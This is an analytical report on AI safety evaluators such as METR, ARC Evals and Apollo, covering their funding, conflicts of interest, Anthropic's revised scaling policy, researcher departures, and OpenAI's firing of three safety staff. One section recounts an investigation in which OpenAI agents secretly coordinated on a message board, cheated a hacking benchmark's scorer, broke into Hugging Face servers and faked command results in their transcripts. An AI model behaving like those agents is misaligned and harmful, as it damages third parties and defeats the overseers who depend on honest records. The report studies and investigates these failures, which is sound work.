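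Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to have doubled the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms together normally brought a ninefold gain each year, the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to define, and it revised the definition in both April and July.

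Anthropic's scaling policy no longer requires the company to stop when it is in a close race against careless competitors. In 2023, ARC Evals allowed a company to continue in this situation only as an emergency exception, but at Anthropic this exception has become the normal rule. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain in a risk report how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

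Outside experts will review some of these reports. Karnofsky wants reviewers who hold no Anthropic shares and have no other connections that could look like a conflict of interest. Ties between Anthropic and the AI safety community helped the policy spread, but he expects them to make such reviewers hard to find, because many Anthropic employees are part of that community socially and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the work.

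### Promises and the people who relied on them

Many readers objected. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited people to hold it to the thresholds. The commenter accepted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, but said its employees had dismissed anyone who expected it to do so to avoid a pause. According to the commenter, employees had also insisted that security against state-backed hackers was achievable.

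The commenter's main written example was an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a narrower question, whether the policy stated the conditions for a pause, and that it clearly did. He added that he had always expected scaling policies to work by becoming regulation, an outcome he now considered extremely unlikely. His defence is fair to the wording, but it would not satisfy someone who had asked to find out what the company would do.

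Another critic argued that the link between danger and a pause was the main safety argument for scaling policies, and that many people had relied on it, even "making career decisions on the basis of" it. If so, the policy helped move people into the labs. The participant who had complained about METR's use of talent estimated that roughly 60% of the field's people and money went to such plans. This person first attributed most of Anthropic's safety work to the scaling policy, then reduced the share to 15–20% after Karnofsky objected. These figures are one person's rough guesses.

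Karnofsky replied to the critic, "You're welcome to this view, but it isn't mine." He said other large projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and he had expected the same of this one. He thought there was probably some truth in the complaints about promises, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it, and had not come across such a case himself. Another commenter replied that changing a project's direction is different from making safety commitments and then withdrawing them.

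Karnofsky is right that the critics named nobody who had taken a job because of the pause. But this is weak evidence that nobody did, since anyone who did may still work at Anthropic and have little reason to say so. It is safer to conclude that employees led at least some outsiders to expect a firmer commitment than the company had made, and that the effect on careers remains unproven.

One critic objected on strategic grounds, comparing the old policy to nuclear deterrence and arguing that a promise to act against one's own interest can be useful because others believe it and change their behaviour beforehand. Judging the promise only by whether keeping it would make sense at the last moment misses this benefit. Karnofsky answers that today's competition does not work that way, because some companies close to the frontier would welcome a rival's pause. If he is right, Anthropic's promise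 could not have restrained those companies.

One reader was astonished that so few people had raised Karnofsky's financial conflict of interest. He had disclosed in 2023 that he had a stake in Anthropic through his wife, and a binding promise to pause could have cost the company a great deal. This is a good reason to examine his arguments closely, but he held his view before he worked there. The 2023 proposal he helped write already let a company continue if its competitors would not stop.

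### An adviser who changed the idea from inside

In 2023, Karnofsky assumed that companies would know better than he did what they could achieve, and would object to demands they could not meet. He already suspected that nobody could secure model weights against governments if powerful AI arrived soon, but he thought it was worth agreeing that such security was desirable and working towards it. Two years later, he was working at Anthropic and raised objections himself.

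His career is therefore good evidence that people carry ideas into companies, though it gives little reason to think the ideas arrive intact. Someone who helped design a policy has the authority to say what it was for, and can use that authority to weaken the policy as well as defend it. An outsider proposing the same changes would have had less credibility with the safety community, and an executive would have looked more self-interested.

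It is harder to tell whether working at Anthropic changed his mind. From inside the company, he could see practical problems that ARC Evals could not, such as the lack of motivation for distant security goals. He also worked with people who believed in the company, and his household had money in it. Karnofsky blames the policy's design and points out that political support for strict regulation fell far short of what he had hoped for in 2023. He is still trying to spread the idea and hopes other companies will copy the new version.

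### Joe Carlsmith and the question of equity

Joe Carlsmith, another senior figure, moved directly from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In November 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) that he would help design Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its model to have. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he has a doctorate in philosophy and had written reports on AI systems that seek power and on whether they might fake good behaviour during training. His new job let him apply such ideas more directly than a scaling policy would, since he was helping to shape the model itself.

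In the discussion that followed, one reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting equity in Anthropic. The reader argued that someone whose work might show that further training was unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and could affect his decisions as well as his beliefs. He still planned to accept the equity, at least for the time being. He wanted to be able to donate some of the money, but he also considered his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later work. He said he might give the equity up if his role or the wider situation changed.

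Another Anthropic employee had never noticed equity affecting arguments for costly safety measures, and thought that friends, colleagues and even the choice to live around San Francisco influenced people's opinions far more. A reader pointed out that people are often unaware of what influences them. Others thought the social pressure was a reason to take more precautions and didn't justify adding financial pressure.

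One participant suggested that equity could help inside the company, because an employee who calls for caution despite standing to lose money may be more persuasive to colleagues who would lose money too. That would do little to reassure outsiders, who cannot easily tell which decisions are in a company's interest. Barnes had dealt with the same problem at METR by selling her OpenAI equity. Carlsmith could have removed this conflict by refusing his Anthropic equity, but he would still have depended on the company for his salary and worked every day among people who wanted it to succeed.

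## Who funded ARC Evals and METR, and the rules against conflicts of interest

Barnes gave up her financial stake in OpenAI by selling her equity in 2023. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier lab employees, but it still depends on donors, some of whom have invested in companies it tests. In 2026, critics argued that METR's rules miss a less direct conflict of interest, because some of the largest fortunes funding AI safety work now grow as Anthropic's value rises.

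### The grants to ARC

ARC Evals was part of ARC until December 2023, so its early funding came through ARC. Open Philanthropy recommended two general support grants to ARC, totaling $1,515,000. The first was $265,000 in March 2022. The second was $1,250,000 over two years, which Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) dates to November. Some accounts put the support at about $265,000 because they leave out the second grant. For example, EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* gives "over $260,000" as of July 2022, before the second grant.

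Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy began as a way to give away the foundation's money, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* In November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and set up funds that other donors can join.

Open Philanthropy described ARC's work as alignment research and did not mention evaluations, but a charity can spend general support on any of its work. If ARC spent the second grant evenly over two years, it had used roughly $680,000 by the time ARC Evals left. Some of that probably paid for testing models.

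ARC also received $1.25 million in 2022 from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set aside the full amount. It considered this an easy decision because it still had most of the grant and other supporters were willing to cover the shortfall. By 2024 it had returned the money to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses.

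Open Philanthropy's second grant was for the same amount and came in the month FTX collapsed. It may have been a replacement, although neither organisation described it as one. FTX's charity was one of ARC's main donors while Barnes was setting up ARC Evals, and FTX was also a major shareholder in Anthropic, having invested about $500 million.

### METR's donors since the split

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and Emerson Collective. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the group raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million was for METR, more than 11 times what Open Philanthropy had given ARC in 2022. METR would work on autonomous agents and RAND on misuse. Jason Matheny,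 who ran RAND, had been an Anthropic trustee until ten months earlier.

METR has also received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists $548,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in the fund's 2025 round. That total includes $428,000 given under a matching pledge, in which a donor promises to add to what others give.

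Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and sits on its board as an observer, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026). Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invested in the same round. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Sciences, now also donates to METR. It lists Neev Parikh, who leads METR's research on whether models can take subversive actions, under its programme on trustworthy AI (*Neev Parikh*).

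METR also lists the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street among its funders. It receives money from pooled funds run by groups such as Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, where fund managers choose the recipients. Jane Street bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares from the bankruptcy estate in 2024, but the donors from the firm gave to METR as individuals.

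| Donor | Money for ARC or METR | Tie to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,515,000 to ARC, 2022 | Gave OpenAI $30 million; its main donor, Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic |
| FTX Foundation | $1.25 million to ARC, 2022, later returned | FTX was a major Anthropic shareholder |
| Audacious Project | About $17 million to METR, 2024 | Indirect, through the sources of some members' fortunes |
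| Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $548,000 to METR, 2025 | Led an Anthropic funding round |
| Schmidt Sciences | To METR, amount not stated | Schmidt invested in Anthropic and ran Google |
| Individuals from Jane Street | To METR, amounts not stated | Their firm bought Anthropic shares |

METR's list of donors does not include Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, but it ends with "many others", so they may still have donated. METR calls the Audacious Project's money its "first institutional-scale funding", which is good evidence that Open Philanthropy made no large direct grant before October 2024. The evidence that it has made none since then is weaker.

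METR does not say why it received no direct grant from Open Philanthropy. One possible reason is that Karnofsky was a METR adviser and a senior figure at Open Philanthropy while his wife was Anthropic's president. A direct grant would have added to these already awkward ties, but it is only a guess that METR or Open Philanthropy avoided one for this reason.

### Advisers and board members

METR's profile *Holden Karnofsky* describes him as a former unpaid adviser and repeats his 2023 disclosure about his marriage. Christiano was a technical adviser too, and METR says he also sat on its board. Neither man is still affiliated with METR. Its profiles don't say when they left, so they don't show whether Karnofsky was still advising METR when he joined Anthropic in January 2025. The dates matter because METR tests Anthropic, and he was already married to its president when he began working there.

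Adam Gleave is an adviser to METR and a member of its board, according to METR's *Adam Gleave*. He runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Gleave also lists seats on the boards of the Safe AI Forum and the London Initiative for Safe AI in *Adam Gleave*. He previously worked at Google DeepMind with Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving, which gives METR's board a connection to DeepMind's safety researchers that does not depend on Barnes. Gleave's positions show how few people oversee much of the field, but this overlap is a milder problem than owning shares in a company METR tests.

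METR has also looked for advice outside the safety community. According to METR, Marco Mascorro became an adviser in April 2025, after working as a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. His investments there included Cursor, a coding tool that relies partly on frontier labs' models. Partners in such firms often keep a share of the profits from past investments, but METR does not say whether Mascorro does.

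As chief operating officer, Rajiv Dattani managed METR's relations with labs, government evaluators and funders. He had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he specialised in strategy, risk and regulation, most recently for financial companies (METR, *Rajiv Dattani*). Giving one person responsibility for both labs and funders is normal in a small nonprofit, but it makes it harder to keep fundraising separate from negotiations over access.

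Barnes appears on the website of LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI systems. LawZero does not state her role.

### What METR accepts and refuses

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations that those employees direct others, such as a foundation or a relative, to make. METR tries to mitigate conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any that remain when it assesses companies.

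The rule on employees used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. On a budget of $10 million, that could have allowed almost $5 million from people whose employers METR was testing. The present ban probably costs METR a lot of money. Transformer reports that Anthropic employees have said they will give away billions of dollars, and METR's ban prevents it from accepting any of that directly.

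The rule, as METR summarises it, seems to leave two gaps. First, former employees can donate even if they still own shares in the company. Barnes herself still owned OpenAI equity for a time after leaving. Second, an Anthropic employee could give to a pooled fund whose managers then choose to support METR, so money from Anthropic shares could reach METR without the employee directing it there. METR could close this second gap by asking pooled funds to exclude such money from its grants, though the funds might find it difficult to separate.

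OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. METR describes the free tokens as significant and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In 2024, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* also acknowledged credits for computing power. Barnes listed free access among METR's "conflicting incentives" and said several labs provided it continuously, even when METR was not evaluating a particular model.

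An evaluator must use a company's model to test it, so some free access is reasonable. Free tokens for everyday engineering are harder to justify, because METR could buy them. Several competing companies provide these tokens, which makes METR less dependent on any one company but not independent of the industry. METR doesn't publish the tokens' value, so outsiders can't compare it with the donations METR receives.

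METR also gets some money from governments. The UK AI Security Institute is a donor, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. That office helps enforce the European Union's AI law, so one of METR's clients regulates the companies METR tests. Any bias from this contract would more likely make METR too strict than too lenient.

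Outsiders depend on METR to disclose its remaining conflicts of interest. Its confidentiality policy, which METR described in February 2026, sorts information, including information about funding and relationships with labs, into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. METR has good reasons to protect donors' privacy and companies' secrets, but the policy makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether a disclosure is complete.

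The policy also allows staff to comment on labs only on the basis of public information, and they should avoid sweeping judgements except in official statements. They may say, for example, that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. The rule limits leaks and careless remarks, but it also means critics can't treat an employee's silence about a company as evidence of bias.

### Apollo Research's paid model

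Apollo Research, an evaluator known for testing whether models deceive their developers, charges the companies it works for. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as they would in a mature industry. It will not accept work if the payment depends on the result. It accepts contract payments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, but not grants or investments.

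Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. METR's policy is broader but less definite. In its public summary, METR promises to mitigate conflicts of all kinds where possible and disclose the rest. Apollo's rule might not cover Ajeya Cotra, for example, whose husband sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, because a family tie to a director is not necessarily a financial interest. METR's wording covers such a tie but does not require her to stand aside.

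| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from companies | None accepted | Market price, whatever the result |
| Other gifts from companies | Accepts free model use | No separate grants or investments |
| Gifts from lab employees | Refused | Not addressed in its published norms |
| Staff conflicts | Mitigate where possible, otherwise disclose | Anyone with a financial interest stands aside |

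Each approach exposes the evaluator to a different pressure. Apollo cannot lose its fee for one evaluation by reporting bad news, but the company it evaluated may hire someone else next time. Financial auditors have the same problem, which is one reason many countries regulate auditors and require companies to be audited. AI companies, by contrast, mostly choose whether to hire an evaluator. METR has no fee to lose, but it needs donors to keep giving and companies to keep sharing their models.

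In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. As a business it can seek investors as well as clients, so its ownership will matter more. For METR, the equivalent problem is who its donors are and where they get their money.

### The charge of dependence on Anthropic's shares

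*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay from within the effective altruism movement, argues that the movement drew its members into AI companies by making AI safety a priority. In its account, some of those companies became extremely valuable and made their employees rich, and these employees are now giving money to the movement's organisations, including some that evaluate the same companies. The author invites readers to judge each step of the argument for themselves.

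Kevin Bass (2026) made a harsher accusation on X on 14 September. Bass wrote that Moskovitz had put $500 million of Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, that the stock was worth more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that METR "cannot afford to disrupt that growth". Bass also called for a congressional investigation and said METR was on Anthropic's payroll, which conflicts with METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies.

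A more careful version of the charge is that donors' investments could influence METR even if nobody pays it for a favourable result. If a few donors fund much of AI safety research and hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares, a damaging finding about Anthropic could reduce the money available to METR, to the groups it recruits from and to the places where its staff might work next. That prospect could make people more cautious without anyone mentioning it.

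The first part of this argument, that important donors own Anthropic shares, is largely right. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in 2021. Bass's figures for Good Ventures are unconfirmed. As an American private foundation, Good Ventures must publish annual tax returns listing its investments and grants, so readers can check the figures there, although the 2026 return may not appear until late 2027. The foundation began with a Facebook fortune and was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, so the field would not lose all its support if Anthropic's shares fell.

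The evidence that these donors pay for METR is much weaker. Good Ventures' documented grants went to ARC in 2022, and the second was meant to last only two years. Tallinn's $548,000 is a clear link between METR and an Anthropic investor, but it is about 3% the size of the Audacious Project's grant. It would pay for little more than one employee at the top of METR's advertised salary range. Schmidt's contribution could be larger, and so could the money that reaches METR through pooled funds, but no one can tell unless METR publishes the amounts.

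The charge is also too broad if it counts every indirect tie. Scott's fortune came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic, and the Gates Foundation's came largely from Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. An evaluator that refused money from donors with such ties could hardly accept a large gift from anyone in the technology industry. It makes more sense to ask how much of a donor's wealth depends on the company being tested, and how much of the evaluator's budget depends on that donor.

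SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, is a clearer example by that standard. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is its main funder and that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on technical projects, including the rating method. Anthropic consistently comes first among the 12 companies SaferAI rates, but even a close financial tie does not show that the ratings are wrong. SaferAI has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, and the essay describes SaferAI's criticisms as specific and substantial.

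METR's published work on Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic's investors influence METR's findings. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. After seeing the report and some non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. An evaluator trying to protect Anthropic's value would probably not have published that. But criticism of its reasoning would probably harm Anthropic less than a finding that a model is too dangerous to sell, so one review is a limited test of METR's independence.

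Bass argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, but also that warnings about AI help the company by creating hype and encouraging regulation that favours it. By this reasoning, a reassuring report would protect Anthropic's share price and an alarming one would promote its products. Because the theory fits both outcomes, it would be hard to disprove with any number of reviews, and it cannot show whether METR has softened a particular result.

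METR does not appear to have answered Bass. In general, it holds that independent funding helps keep its research accurate and lets it pursue the most promising work. That answers the accusation that Anthropic pays it, but not the concern about donors who own Anthropic shares. METR could address much of that concern by publishing how much each major donor gives and any large stake the donor has in a company METR tests.

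## Safety researchers moving from the companies to METR in 2026

Few of METR's early staff had worked at a frontier lab. In September 2026, two safety researchers announced that they had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join it, and both said they were worried about how fast AI was advancing. METR had just worked inside OpenAI, at the company's invitation, to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents. About five weeks after METR published its findings, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed its technical contact for the investigation.

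### The new arrivals

Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic until late August. His manager was Evan Hubinger, who had defended the wording of Anthropic's scaling policy to its critics. On 11 September, Benton wrote that he would soon join METR.

Josh Engels was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He worked on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and on stress-testing alignment. Before that he was a PhD student in Max Tegmark's research group, where he studied the inner workings of neural networks.

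Both men warned that AI systems were improving faster than the safeguards and public oversight meant to control them, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). They told NBC News they wanted more openness about incidents involving advanced AI. At METR, they planned to investigate cases where AI systems depart from people's instructions or intentions.

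A few days earlier, another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and publicly accused the leading companies of moving too fast. Benton had already left by then, but he said Coxon's resignation made him want to explain his decision sooner than he had planned.

Ryan Greenblatt joined METR from another nonprofit, the safety organisation Redwood Research, rather than from a lab. Redwood's community had supplied many of ARC Evals' first recruits. Greenblatt was still on Redwood's staff in August, when he worked on the OpenAI investigation under contract to METR, which now lists him among its technical staff.

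The same staff list includes Tom Cunningham and Rif A. Saurous, but it gives only names and job titles, so it doesn't show whether either came from a lab. Only Benton and Engels clearly moved from frontier labs. Two people are a noticeable addition to an organisation that had 35 staff in August, especially when one of them had run a team, but they are a small loss to the labs, since Barnes had named 30 experienced safety researchers at Anthropic alone.

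### Benton's argument

Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the companies are racing to build AI that can improve itself, and that progress could become uncontrollable if they succeed. He thought people might share the world within a couple of years with agents smarter than any human, whose aims might differ from those of their overseers, and he wrote that humanity might not survive.

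He blamed competition, which he said pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Suppose two companies would each prefer a world in which both devoted a fifth of their computing power to safety. A company that does this alone falls behind, so each has a reason to devote less whatever the other does, and both end up with less safety than they wanted.

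Benton applied this to his former employer, Anthropic, as well. It had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's, but he thought that was partly luck. He described colleagues who were terrified of the systems they were building and felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

He thought even holding progress at its current pace could be a win, and he was optimistic that engineers could build the technical means to do it. But he thought that politicians lacked the will to act, and that companies that agreed with each other to slow down might be breaking competition law.

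Benton chose METR because he doubted that the political will would appear while nobody outside the companies could see what they were doing. He thought a company could lose control of its systems, or its AI could begin improving itself very rapidly, without the public ever finding out. He hoped METR could show that independent checks were possible, which would change the companies' incentives and let them deal with the risks.

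In February, Anthropic had used much the same account of competition to justify its new scaling policy. Benton agreed with that account but concluded that if competition keeps any company from being careful by itself, somebody outside has to be able to check all of them. Karnofsky told his critics that some companies would welcome a rival's pause. If he is right, showing those companies that checks are possible will not make them cooperate, and only a government could.

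Benton's argument is weakest where it moves from visibility to political will, because people can learn about a danger and still disagree about what to do, or lose interest. He is more convincing about the mood inside Anthropic, which he saw for himself, although he had reason to think well of the organisation he was about to join.

Benton's demands also went further than the 2023 proposals. He wanted companies to disclose how quickly their models were improving and how close they were to AI that improves itself, and to report safety incidents and near misses under stricter rules. Each company had written its own limits for the previous three years, and Benton wanted their safety frameworks to meet common minimum standards, with independent assessors checking that they did.

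### What former employees bring with them

In 2023, METR mainly had an idea to offer the labs, and it needed people inside who would listen. By 2026, it wanted to know which models the labs used internally, what their monitoring missed, and how agents behaved when nobody was watching closely. Little of this is public, and much of it is hard to interpret without experience with similar systems.

A former employee can help without revealing secrets. Benton presumably still owes Anthropic confidentiality, as people leaving the labs generally do, but he knows what kinds of records an AI company keeps, which teams are likely to hold them, and what an ordinary experiment looks like. If a company offers one week of logs, an evaluator who has run such experiments is more likely to ask what happened during training in the months before. Semiconductor engineers took the same kind of practical knowledge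 with them when they changed employers in Silicon Valley.

The situation differs from 2023 only in degree. Barnes had already left OpenAI in 2022 with experience of testing unreleased models, and METR still comments on companies' policies. But researchers are now leaving the labs specifically to investigate how AI systems go wrong, and are saying so in public.

This knowledge will also go out of date as Anthropic's models and tools change. In a year or two, Benton may know little more about its current systems than any other well-informed outsider, though his general sense of how a lab works should last longer.

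Recruits from the labs also bring conflicts of interest. Benton may one day assess the work of friends, including his former manager. He did not say in his essay whether he still owned shares in Anthropic, and METR's rules would require it to deal with any such stake or disclose it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating.

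In the same announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. METR can narrow that gap by hiring former employees, or a company can let METR's staff in, as OpenAI did in August.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behavior.

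Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Greenblatt. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of METR's report, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice because the early data had gaps.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised the findings. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent has to break into a program through a weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. The agents were supposed to work separately. On 8 July, one that had decided its task was impossible to solve honestly set up a message board in a storage system the others could reach.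 More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them cheat on any task. But they had read the research paper describing the test and wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they looked for ways to make a cheat look like honest work. They replaced the programs they were meant to attack with easier ones, and some deliberately ended their own runs to find out how the scorer worked and report back to the rest.

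The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this. One agent found login credentials for the site and later designed a malicious dataset that, once uploaded, made the server return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using the method, and 700 eventually joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how to fool the scorer.

The investigators could make that last finding because OpenAI gave them transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Hugging Face could see from its own servers that someone had broken in, but an outsider without those transcripts could hardly have discovered why.

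The agents had also tried to falsify those transcripts. In more than 96 of them, over 7% of the total, an agent faked the result of a command. The investigators said the examples they saw were obvious tests of the trick, and they saw no sign that agents had managed to alter the original records. They also found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on narrow limits:

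| | Available or in scope | Unavailable or out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Almost entirely 7–13 July | Unauthorised message boards during training since May; the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Questions | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together | Whether safeguards worked, how far the breach went, and whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes were adequate |
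| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with staff | OpenAI's own report before publication |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which did roughly 5% of the activity | The internal model that did most of the rest, which OpenAI had shut down |

These limits ruled out a full investigation of root causes. The agents had been using such message boards in training for about two months before the attack, so the habit began before the period under study. The agreement also kept METR from examining the questions that would probably embarrass OpenAI most, such as why its safeguards failed and why it took so long to notice.

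The three people also had only six days, which left each of them about 72 transcripts a day, so they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In at least one case, the AI's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

METR took no payment, although OpenAI supplied tokens that would have cost a customer about $400,000. OpenAI had the right to redact confidential material. METR stated that, apart from redactions disclosed in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, which is reassuring about the parts METR examined.

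Greenblatt praised OpenAI for setting an excellent precedent. On 9 September, however, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask why it had supplied data for only a limited period, whether it had refused METR or Redwood anything they requested, and whether the two organizations had unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole operation. METR could report the limits it had accepted, but a senator was better placed to demand an explanation for them.

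METR has done other reviews with similar access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes one of them, for which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra's family tie to the OpenAI Foundation's board came after the investigation, since Christiano joined it two weeks after METR published its findings.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

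On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was also METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI accused all three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Tech Times UK's early report, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), said some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR.

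Korbak said OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

The other two gave different accounts. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they had not finished. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

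On 8 October, they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's new Astra model to the press. They described working with outsiders as part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and they said in the letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

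OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). It said that a company doing such work needs a high degree of trust. It had also told Forlini, without giving details, that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules.

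Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. OpenAI has published no evidence, perhaps because it is confidential or weak, and the researchers were defending their reputations. Both sides could be partly right about Korbak, since someone whose job is to share information with an evaluator can share more than the company meant to allow, particularly if nobody wrote down the limits. Of the three accounts, only Korbak's ties a dismissal directly to METR, and Wang's concerns a different matter.

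Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators. The three researchers said their colleagues were becoming afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. Employees who do not know what Korbak did wrong cannot know how to avoid it, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. METR lost its contact, although nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it meant to punish METR.

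A company can quickly end a personal tie of this kind. Korbak knew what METR had asked for, what OpenAI had agreed to provide and whom to ask for the rest. Once he lost access to the company, he could no longer learn more, and he probably still had to keep what he knew confidential. His successor has good reason to be more careful. Companies also control access for people who have moved the other way, to METR. Anthropic can decide whether to let Benton back into its offices, though it cannot stop him from using his judgement at METR.

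The three researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They urged it to keep its commitment to place such auditors inside the company. An agreement between organisations would survive the departure of any one employee, but OpenAI could withdraw from a voluntary one unless a contract or law prevented it.

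## Did shared people or outside pressure spread scaling policies?

In 2023 no law or contract required an AI company to have a scaling policy. By March 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Former colleagues could have brought the idea to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first three to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had no comparable ties and published only around a deadline they had agreed with governments. But ARC was also advising some governments, so the influence of shared people is hard to separate from outside pressure.

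### Seven companies and their first policies

| Company | Ties to ARC or METR before its first policy | First scaling policy | Latest major government event before it |
|---|---|---|---|
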